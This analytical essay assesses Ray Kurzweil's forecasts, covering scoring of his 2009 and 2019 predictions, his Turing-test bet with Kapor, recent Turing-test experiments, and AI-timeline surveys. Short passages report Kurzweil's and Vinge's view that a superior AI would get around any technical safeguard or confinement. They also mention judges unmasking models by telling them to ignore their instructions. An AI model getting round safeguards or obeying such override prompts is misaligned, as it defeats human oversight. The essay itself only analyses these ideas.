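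Allen seems to have been right about neuroscience. His argument does less to rule out human-level AI, since engineers have made large gains by training neural networks whose workings they only partly understand. The complexity brake would apply to AI too if further gains required engineers to understand those networks more fully.

The Australian economist John Quiggin took the hardware trend seriously and asked how it would affect the rest of the economy. In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, Quiggin (2005) thought that technological change had become very slow outside computing and communications. He opened with the example of Kurzweil's book, which took weeks to reach him from America, as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. An internet user could download shelves of books in minutes.

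Quiggin argued that what happens next depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, or how much more of it people buy when the price falls. If the price halves ten times and the elasticity is 1.5, total spending on computing grows 32-fold, and the industry takes up a growing share of the economy. If the elasticity is 0.5, spending falls to one thirty-second, and computing becomes almost free while the rest of the economy carries on as before. Only an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge, gives the steady growth of around 3 percent a year that rich countries were used to.

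Kurzweil's calculation keeps yearly spending at a trillion dollars or more while the price of computing falls by a factor of a billion. That can happen only if the elasticity averages at least one and people find uses for a billion times as much computing. An elasticity of 0.8 would cut spending by a factor of about 60. In 2005 Quiggin thought the true value was a bit greater than one. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

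So far the economy has not sped up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that American growth stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. The steady growth counts against his expectation that faster technology would show up as faster growth, though it doesn't test the computing trend itself.

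Quiggin reposted his review in 2012 as *Singularity review repost*, seeing little need to change it, and again in October 2026. The title and subtitle of Quiggin (2026), *The Singularity has been postponed*, compare superhuman AI to fusion power, which is jokingly said to be always 20 years away. Twenty years from October 2026 is October 2046, a year later than the 2045 date Kurzweil gave in 2005. He has kept that date ever since, so the joke fits the field better than it fits him.

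A month later Quiggin was more cautious. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he described one future in which superintelligent AI takes over the economy and another in which AI transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves most others unchanged. He found the second a little more plausible but thought no one could tell for sure.

### Kurzweil on danger

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people who thought they had a hand "on the plug" were under an illusion. He also expected the new intelligences to look like "transcendent servants" to people who chose to remain unenhanced, and he thought satisfying those people's wishes would take only a trivial part of the machines' power. His remarks about control therefore read like a warning only out of context.

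Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew a much darker conclusion from the same forecasts. In his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in 2000, he recalled being alarmed by a conversation with Kurzweil and by an early copy of Kurzweil's 1999 book. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups, or even individuals, make things that copy themselves and spread. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies.

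Kurzweil opposed relinquishment but defended Joy's view of what was possible. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they were, at the current rate of progress. He added that the rate was doubling every decade, so the same progress would take only 25 years.

Joy's essay is good evidence for the skeptics' premise that AI warnings rest on singularity forecasts. He took his sense of urgency and much of his picture of future machines from Kurzweil and Moravec. If their curves are wrong, so is his timetable. But his fear of engineered diseases depends only on biotechnology improving, whether or not computers ever become intelligent.

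Kurzweil gave his full answer in the 2005 book's chapter on promise and peril. He thought a broad ban would deny people enormous benefits and drive research underground, where nobody could watch it. He preferred narrow limits on especially dangerous work, along with heavy investment in defences, such as systems to detect and treat new pathogens.

Kurzweil admitted that this would not be enough for AI, because a greater intelligence would find a way around any purely technical safeguard designed by a lesser one. Vinge had made much the same argument against confining AI and concluded that humanity might go extinct. Kurzweil thought the best protection was an open society that valued liberty, tolerance and knowledge, since AI would develop within that society and share its values.

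In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Kurzweil declined to sign. He thought the criterion was too vague, and that companies and countries that paused might fall far behind the others. He also didn't want to delay advances in medicine, education and energy, and believed more targeted measures could address the signatories' concerns.

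Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* includes a chapter called "Peril", which discusses AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In the introduction, he writes that if people fail to meet the challenges of the coming decades, "our very survival is in question", and he names a devastating pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines as possible catastrophes. The New Republic's *The Prophet* therefore goes too far when it claims that for Kurzweil the singularity "still promises only deliverance".

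Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s, making AI an extension of them rather than a competitor. If he is right, asking whether humans can control superintelligent AI is a little like asking whether they can control their own minds. This is his biggest difference from people who warn of losing control of AI. They expect AI to be a separate system with its own goals, and they see no reason why those goals should match ours just because we built it.

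Kurzweil's schedule leaves time for their fear to come true. He expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and to become superintelligent during the 2030s, while the brain connections that could merge people with it are still being developed. The merger also depends on nanotechnology, a field where Quiggin saw a lot of hype and little real progress in 2005. If AI arrives on schedule but the brain connections come decades late, people will spend those decades living alongside a separate superintelligence. By Kurzweil's own account, no technical safeguard would then protect them, and they would have to rely on the machines having absorbed human values.

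## How Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019 turned out

Many of Kurzweil's older forecasts can now be checked, unlike those for 2029 and 2045. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and makes more than a hundred testable predictions about 2009 alone. Kurzweil says he got 86 percent of them right. One group of outside volunteers put the figure at 42 percent, and another put it at 30 percent.

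### The scores

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that the book made 108 predictions for that year and that picking out seven was unfair. By his count, 89 were "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. The science journalist John Rennie calculated this as a score of 94.4 percent in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), but was not persuaded by it.

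Nine months after that reply, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in the same book. He graded 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The often repeated figure of 86 percent combines the first two groups, 127 of 147.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, independently tested Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil*. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes the method. Armstrong broke the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them in random order as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Each volunteer rated at least ten statements, and one rated all 172, for a total of 531 ratings. Armstrong counted a statement as true if it had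 come true by 2011.

A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, judged the predictions much more harshly. Armstrong and his co-authors trust its result less because that test wasn't randomized or blinded.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, this time split into 105 statements. Thirty-four volunteers gave a total of 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them completed the whole list. He asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019, ignoring the pandemic, and to disregard how bold or trivial a statement was. Just over half the ratings were a plain "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false.

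| Who scored, and for which year | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2009 | 86% | None | 14%, mostly "partially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2019 | 24% | 10% | About 65% |

Other reviewers were also unimpressed. Alex Knapp reviewed the 2009 predictions for Forbes and found most of them wrong, according to The New Atlantis. A stricter review graded well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list and gave Kurzweil 7 percent for accuracy, using Wikipedia's list of his predictions. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10, so Kurzweil's score was ordinary for the group. The reviewer thought the weak forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and seldom studied their mistakes, while the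 better ones knew a field in depth. But the reviewer picked most of the better forecasters from memory, which makes that contrast less reliable than the low scores. The 7 percent also can't be compared directly with Armstrong's figures, because it comes from one person grading a different list.

### Why the scores differ

Much of the disagreement is about words like "common" and "routinely". Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would routinely include cameras and reliably recognize their owners' faces, and he graded this correct while noting that face recognition was "not widely used yet". He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk and pointing out that some devices had several processor cores. A volunteer who took "typically" and "computer" in their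 usual senses would have marked this prediction false.

IEEE Spectrum objects that Kurzweil switches between loose and literal readings as it suits him. He read "personal computers" loosely enough to include music players. But when critics said that hardly anyone wore glasses that projected images into the eye, he replied that he had predicted only that such displays would exist, not that they would be common.

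Kurzweil's grades sometimes contradict his own evidence. He predicted that volunteers' idle computers, linked over the internet, would form virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain, which he estimated at 20 million billion calculations per second. He graded this prediction "correct" rather than "essentially correct", although the largest such network he cited ran at just under 4 million billion, about a fifth of that capacity.

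Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two extra years, so being a year or two late explains less of the gap than one might expect. Kurzweil would accept longer delays, though. He argued that if a computer first passed for human in 2033 instead of 2029, his vision would still be "essentially correct", since his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen. That is a reasonable reply to someone who said "never", but it doesn't help someone who planned a business around the date. Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because inventions usually fail through bad timing.

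The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true. Kurzweil gets one out of two if the statements count separately, but zero out of one if they count as a single prediction that is right only when both are true.

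Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* disagreed about which rule was fair. One said that "A, though B" makes two claims and should earn two marks. Another said that the remark about local roads only clarifies the claim about intelligent ones, so it adds almost no information. The second reader has the better case here, since it was already obvious in 1999 that most local roads would stay as they were.

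Counting statements separately can also lower a forecaster's score. If three statements depend on a fourth that is false, a scorer records four failures by counting them separately but only one by treating them as a block.

Kurzweil often splits a sentence into separately graded predictions in ways that help his score. He had written that virtually all communication would be encrypted, with keys available to government authorities. He graded the claim about encryption partially correct and the claim about government keys correct. He also marked himself correct twice for saying that games would not yet have a satisfactory artificial sense of touch and that this lack would keep virtual sex out of the mainstream. Both statements are true, but most people in 1999 would have agreed with them.

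Many of the predictions also depend on the same trends. Another reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that someone who expects Moore's law to continue can state this once or make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software that depends on faster chips. If the trend holds, most of those predictions come true together, so 147 predictions like these provide much less evidence about a forecaster than 147 unrelated ones would.

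A percentage score means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent in the stricter review of futurists, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against rash ones. A forecaster who got 30 percent of wild claims right would be remarkable. Armstrong first wrote that even 30 percent was much better than chance. When a reader asked how he had worked out the chance rate, he called it a subjective impression and said there was no decent way to establish the rate.

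It would be better to compare the predictions with what other people expected at the time. IEEE Spectrum does this for a prediction from Kurzweil's 1990 book, that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. Admirers cite it as foreseeing the internet. The prediction was right, but France had already had a version of this for years. By 1987, the French were using almost three million terminals of the state's Minitel service to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers. The service also sold train tickets. A similar comparison for the 1999 book would require opinions of each prediction recorded before 2009, and nobody seems to have collected them.

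Finally, the scores depend partly on who does the judging. Kurzweil had a reputation to protect, and some of the products he offered as evidence came from his own companies. The volunteers had less at stake but may not have known about the newest devices, which would bias them toward "false". Two groups using the same scale differed by 12 percentage points, a rough measure of the judge's influence. Even the more favourable group's score was 44 points below Kurzweil's own.

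### Hits and misses by field

Kurzweil did well on the price of computing in 2009. He had predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. By then a $500 graphics card had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion, and the rest of the machine cost another $500. He did worse on supercomputers. He expected one to reach 20,000 trillion calculations per second by 2009, but by then the IBM machine he cited had just passed 1,000 trillion.

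He also said three-dimensional chips, built in stacked layers, would be in common use. In January 2010 he claimed that "many if not most" semiconductors were already made this way. In October he narrowed the claim to the chips in image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but still graded the prediction correct. IEEE Spectrum called stacked chips a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6 percent of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015.

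Kurzweil's software predictions had mixed results. For 2009 he predicted that people would create most text by dictation. They did not, but he gave himself partial credit because dictation apps had just become popular. His software predictions for 2019 look better. He correctly expected neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, to be widely used. He paired them with genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a kind of artificial evolution, but these never became nearly as important. A reader who revisited *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought Kurzweil had consistently expected too much change in hardware and biology but had been much better on software.

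Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality were his least accurate. He had predicted that by 2009 interactive games would routinely surround players with sights and sounds, and he graded this correct by citing consoles such as the Nintendo Wii, even though people play them in front of an ordinary television. His virtual reality predictions for 2019 were too far off for even a generous grader to mark correct, and Armstrong singled out virtual reality as the subject that had hurt Kurzweil's score most.

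In nanotechnology, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous machines, built atom by atom, with their own computers on board. He gave himself partial credit because scientists could place single atoms precisely and chip features had shrunk to about 30 nanometres, but neither is an autonomous machine. He also predicted that lattices of carbon nanotubes would be a prevalent form of computer circuitry by 2019, but manufacturers were still using silicon.

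His medical predictions were too hopeful as well. In the book, he expected drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply to help reduce cancer. A fictional woman from the future tells him that he understated the case, because such treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He answers that this was "not a prediction I was willing to make". IEEE Spectrum calls this having it both ways. In 2001 he expected medicine to reach longevity escape velocity within ten years. He based this on a current gain in life expectancy of almost half a year per year, but the actual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

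Kurzweil also predicted that the American economy would grow continuously through 2019, but in 2007 it entered its worst recession since the 1930s.

### Predictions that came true late

Some of the predictions that failed in 2009 were just too early. IBM's Sequoia supercomputer reached a peak speed of 20 million billion calculations per second in 2012, and stacked chips became standard in flash memory later that decade. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated between languages as they spoke. Only a handful of new apps did this in 2009, but in September 2025 Apple built live translation into ordinary iPhone calls. That same month, Meta began selling glasses with a display in one lens that can show captions and translations during a conversation.

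Other predictions came true later or in a different form. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, including on some freeways. They navigate with sensors and software in the car rather than the intelligent roads that Kurzweil expected for 2009, which still don't exist. He also predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place remotely. Both predictions came true temporarily in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

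Armstrong mentions a suggestion that the predictions for 2009 were mostly right by 2019, which would make Kurzweil a reliable forecaster whose dates are ten years too early. One of Armstrong's readers thought it more likely that everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expects, so the predictions for 2019 would mostly come true in 2039. Both ideas are hard to test because most of the predictions stay true once they become true, so Kurzweil's score will tend to rise with time whether or not either idea is right. A prediction made in 1999 for 2009 that comes true in 2025 is also 16 years late, which is longer than the ten years it was meant to look ahead.

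### What $4,000 was supposed to buy in 2019

Kurzweil's predictions about the price of computing should be his most accurate, because his whole method is to extend that trend. The book forecast that in 2019, $4,000 in 1999 dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain, or 20 million billion calculations per second. In 2009, $1,000 bought about one trillion calculations per second. To meet the forecast, the amount of computing a dollar buys had to grow 5,000-fold in ten years, doubling about every ten months. If it doubled every sixteen months, as in his later figures, it would grow about 180-fold in ten years and fall short of the forecast by a factor of nearly 30.

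Ordinary buyers were further behind. By 2019 inflation had raised the $4,000 to about $6,100, enough for a computer with five of Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Each card performs about 13 trillion standard calculations per second, so together they reach about one three-hundredth of the forecast. In 2025 the same sum, by then around $7,700, would have bought a machine with three of the newer RTX 5090 cards at list price, which together reach about a sixtieth of the 2019 forecast. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic that runs much faster, which would shrink both gaps, but Kurzweil counted the standard kind when he graded his prediction for 2009.

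Kurzweil used the same method for both years, but itworked for 2009 and failed for 2019. Computing kept getting cheaper, but he wrongly assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. His 2045 date for the singularity requires the same assumption.

### How reliable this makes him

Armstrong and colleagues consider 42 percent impressive, because many statements were specific and some failed only because they were specific. They think the result supports Kurzweil's basic model of steady exponential progress in computing, though they reject his extension of it to biological evolution and all of history. They are much less impressed by how he graded himself. A forecaster who believes he was right 86 percent of the time has little reason to change his approach, so they advise paying more attention to Kurzweil's model than to his judgement.

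That seems right for predictions ten years ahead, but the results for 2019 call for more caution about the model as well. His score fell from 42 percent to about 24 when the horizon doubled. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because different volunteers rated different statements, but small errors in a growth rate do compound over time. His record gives good reason to expect cheaper computing and better software, but his dates are unreliable, especially where a prediction needs new materials, medical progress or millions of people to change their habits. His misses were mostly too early. Someone correcting for this should make his remaining dates later, though we can't tell from the record by how much, and should not conclude that the events will never happen.

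The scored statements are about things like keyboards, classrooms, chips and glasses, and hardly any concern AI risk. The book comes closest to the subject in its fictional conversations, from which Armstrong and colleagues draw two predictions. The first is that people will see feelings in machines very unlike themselves, and the second is that social ties between people and AI systems will hold a mixed society together. They thought the first was a fairly safe prediction, since people were already attributing feelings to simple chatbots in the 1960s. The second, which none of the volunteers scored, matters far more for AI safety. It is open to dispute because customs and pressures that work on humans might not affect an alien kind of mind.

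## The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and the record of other AI timelines

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029, sixteen years before the date he gives for the singularity. He tied this forecast to the Turing test, so it is easier to check than most of his others. In his 2005 book, quoted by AI Impacts, he wrote that computers would pass the test "by the end of the 2020s" and that this would show intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which.

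### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

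Kapor argued that a computer would not understand subtle human experiences and emotions, and that this would show in conversation. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil replied with his usual argument that reverse-engineering the brain would supply the software.

Turing left out many details of his test, such as how long the conversation should last and how skilled the judges should be. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives rules to fill these gaps. A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and a third whom those two choose. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats for two hours with each of the three foils and with the computer, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials. The foils and the computer may all invent their life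 stories.

At least two of the three judges must call the computer human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the foils.

The ranking makes the test hard even for a perfect imitator. If judges who couldn't identify the machine ranked all four candidates at random, it would have at least an even chance of passing a given trial but could easily fail. The rules don't set how many trials it has to pass. Other terms favour Kurzweil. He wins if any computer passes before the end of 2029, and he can call for extra sessions if he raises the money, so a failed attempt would not lose him the bet.

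Kurzweil has so far insisted on a rigorous Turing test. In 2014, contest organizers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

### Language models that pass shorter tests

The first strong claims came in 2025, from experiments that Jones and Bergen later published in a journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, a judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was human. They analysed 1,023 games.

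Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time. A machine that judges can't distinguish from a person should score about 50 percent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 percent, which shows that the judges could at least recognize a weak imitation.

Jones and Bergen told both models to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. When the models were told only to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5's success rate fell to 36 percent and LLaMa's to 38 percent.

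Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Across all the experiments, three systems reached at least 50 percent with suitable instructions: GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-5.

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a newer test, with no time limit, of GPT-5.2 in Finnish (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected it to fail because it had presumably learned from much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. The 36 games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

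With only 36 judges, this result is imprecise. A rough 95 percent confidence interval still allows for judges being right about twice as often as wrong. The program also told GPT-5.2 to match the length of the other respondent's answers, which removed one possible clue.

| | The bet's rules | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes with both candidates at once | 30 to 100 minutes, but only about five questions |
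| Candidates | One computer and three people | One computer and one person | One computer and one person |
| Judges | Three, appointed by a committee with a member from each side | Students and paid online participants | Volunteers from a university database |
| Standard for passing | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of three people | Judges no better than chance at finding the person | Judges no better than chance at finding the person |

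None of these experiments comes close to the bet's conditions, and there is some evidence that the differences matter. Judges did better against LLaMa in longer games. Undergraduates also did better than online participants, picking LLaMa as the human 45 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the online group. Judges were most often right when they typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, such as by telling it to ignore them. Few judges tried this in five minutes, but a committee member representing Kapor would want judges who did. But knowing a lot about language models or frequently using chatbots didn't consistently help.

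The evidence on Kapor's argument is mixed. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the models had been trained on so many descriptions of experiences like being in love. In Finland, judges who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and emotions, did slightly better than chance. Those who relied on language did much worse, because they took slang as a sign of a human and GPT-5.2 used it freely. Segersven and Henttonen also cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not describe fear convincingly. Kapor may be right that some experiences are hard to fake, but most judges don't know which ones to ask about.

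Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was not part of the test, though people often mistake it for the passing mark. It came true about 25 years late. Judges caught older language models more than 90 percent of the time in three-party games, but they were right only 27 percent of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

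As of late 2026, Kurzweil's forecast has about three years left, and it has held up better than his reasons for it. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) finds that, according to Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing power he had projected in 2005, and the brain research he was counting on is also behind his schedule. By August 2025, 525 people had answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the forecasting website Metaculus, and together they gave an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass the bet's version of the test before 2030.

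### Would passing show human-level intelligence?

In the rules of the bet, Kurzweil treats passing the test as proof of human-level intelligence. The argument for this is that a judge can bring up anything, such as a mathematical proof, a joke or advice about a quarrel, so a machine that handles all of these for two hours has shown a wide range of abilities.

Few judges used this freedom. In Jones and Bergen's games, 61 percent of conversations included small talk and only 12 percent tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned style and the flow of the conversation.

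The effect of the persona is better evidence that the test measures something other than intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same abilities in every game, but a few lines of instructions giving it a persona doubled its score. Without them, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program that mostly turns the user's sentences back into questions. Intelligence can even be a handicap, because a model that knows far more than most people has to hide its knowledge. One judge correctly identified a person as human because they had failed to answer something "that any AI should know".

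Two hours of conversation with determined judges would test a machine's ability much better than five minutes of small talk, but it wouldn't show that the machine could run a project for a month, learn a new job or do physical work. If a computer wins the bet for Kurzweil in 2029, his prediction about the Turing test will have come true, but people could still reasonably disagree about whether AI had reached human level. A failure would be just as ambiguous, since a machine could fail by being obviously better than a person.

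### Collected predictions and a spreadsheet error

Kurzweil is one of many people who have predicted a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 such predictions. The most common ones placed AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably and looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

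They had expected poor results. Experts judge best when they make many similar predictions and quickly learn how each turned out, as weather forecasters do. Nobody forecasting human-level AI has had this feedback, because its true date is still unknown.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column called "expert authority", which marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained opinion, as a list of experts. The column contained 62 predictions, exactly the number of experts they reported. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had explained their reasoning only some of the time. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and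 noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong found that 54 percent of predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. The samples are small, but AGI researchers' predictions resembled those of futurists much more than those of other AI researchers.

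The most likely explanation is selection, since people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are also more likely to be published, and that these are the only plausible substantial biases in AI forecasts.

A survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s supports this. The few well-known public predictions from before 1980 gave dates that were too early. Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and most of the computer scientists who answered correctly thought human-level AI was more than forty years away. But the whole survey appears as a single prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's data. The field's reputation for premature forecasts therefore comes partly from which people chose to publish forecasts.

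### What larger groups expect

Surveys reduce this problem by asking many researchers the same question, including those who had not planned to make a prediction. Bostrom took his dates from earlier surveys of this kind. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, which asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the whole series.

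| Who answered, and when | What they were dating | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | The same | 2059 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI at desk work, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
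| The Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

In these answers, the expected wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. That decline doesn't fit the joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Most of the drop came between 2022 and 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The wording of the question affects the forecasts more than eight years of progress. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. Yet researchers expect all occupations to be automated 56 years later than all tasks. The survey offers no firm explanation. People may picture jobs as including things they don't think of as tasks, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of half a century. At least one of the two dates must be a poor guide to what the researchers believe.

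The results also depend on who responds, and in the latest round only 10 percent of the invited researchers did. The survey probably also underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias, since AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their field.

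A single date also doesn't show how unsure people are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range, and combines the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast. In the combined forecast, researchers gave full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. For the panel, AGI means a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. Panelists predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

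Their date of 2050 applies only if this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Combining the two figures gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The chance would then reach 50 percent in the late 2050s.

AI Impacts' definition is in some ways even stricter than the Institute's, because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. AI researchers nevertheless dated AI Impacts' milestone to 2042, eight years before the 2050 date for the Institute's, though a stricter milestone would normally come later. The difference must therefore come from the choice of respondents or the form of the question.

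Metaculus forecasters have moved their dates in both directions, unlike the AI researchers. In July 2026 the site listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system. A year earlier, forecasters had given an 85 percent chance for the Kurzweil bet, which suggests they expect a machine to pass a long Turing test before AI is fully general.

Some researchers think AI has already reached human level under an easier definition. In October 2026 the technology site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 percent thought such AI already existed and another 24 percent expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the disagreement about whether AGI exists today shows how much a predicted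 date depends on the definition.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine, Turing's forecast for 2000 and most of Kurzweil's failed predictions were too early. Recent forecasts have often given dates that were too late.

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked researchers about specific achievements. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI said its model had solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof holds up, AI reached the second milestone in about three years instead of 27. One early success proves little, because a good forecaster should expect half of all events to come before their median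 date, but an error of 24 years is hard to attribute to bad luck.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a smaller error of the same kind. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, in hours of skilled human work. When the Institute's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. Experts expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In another publication that year, the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

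The researchers' later forecasts for high-level machine intelligence also suggest that their earlier dates were too late. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. But the forecasts have changed only three times since 2016, and one large surprise accounts for most of the change. Segersven and Henttonen also underestimated AI when they formally predicted that their Finnish judges would beat chance.

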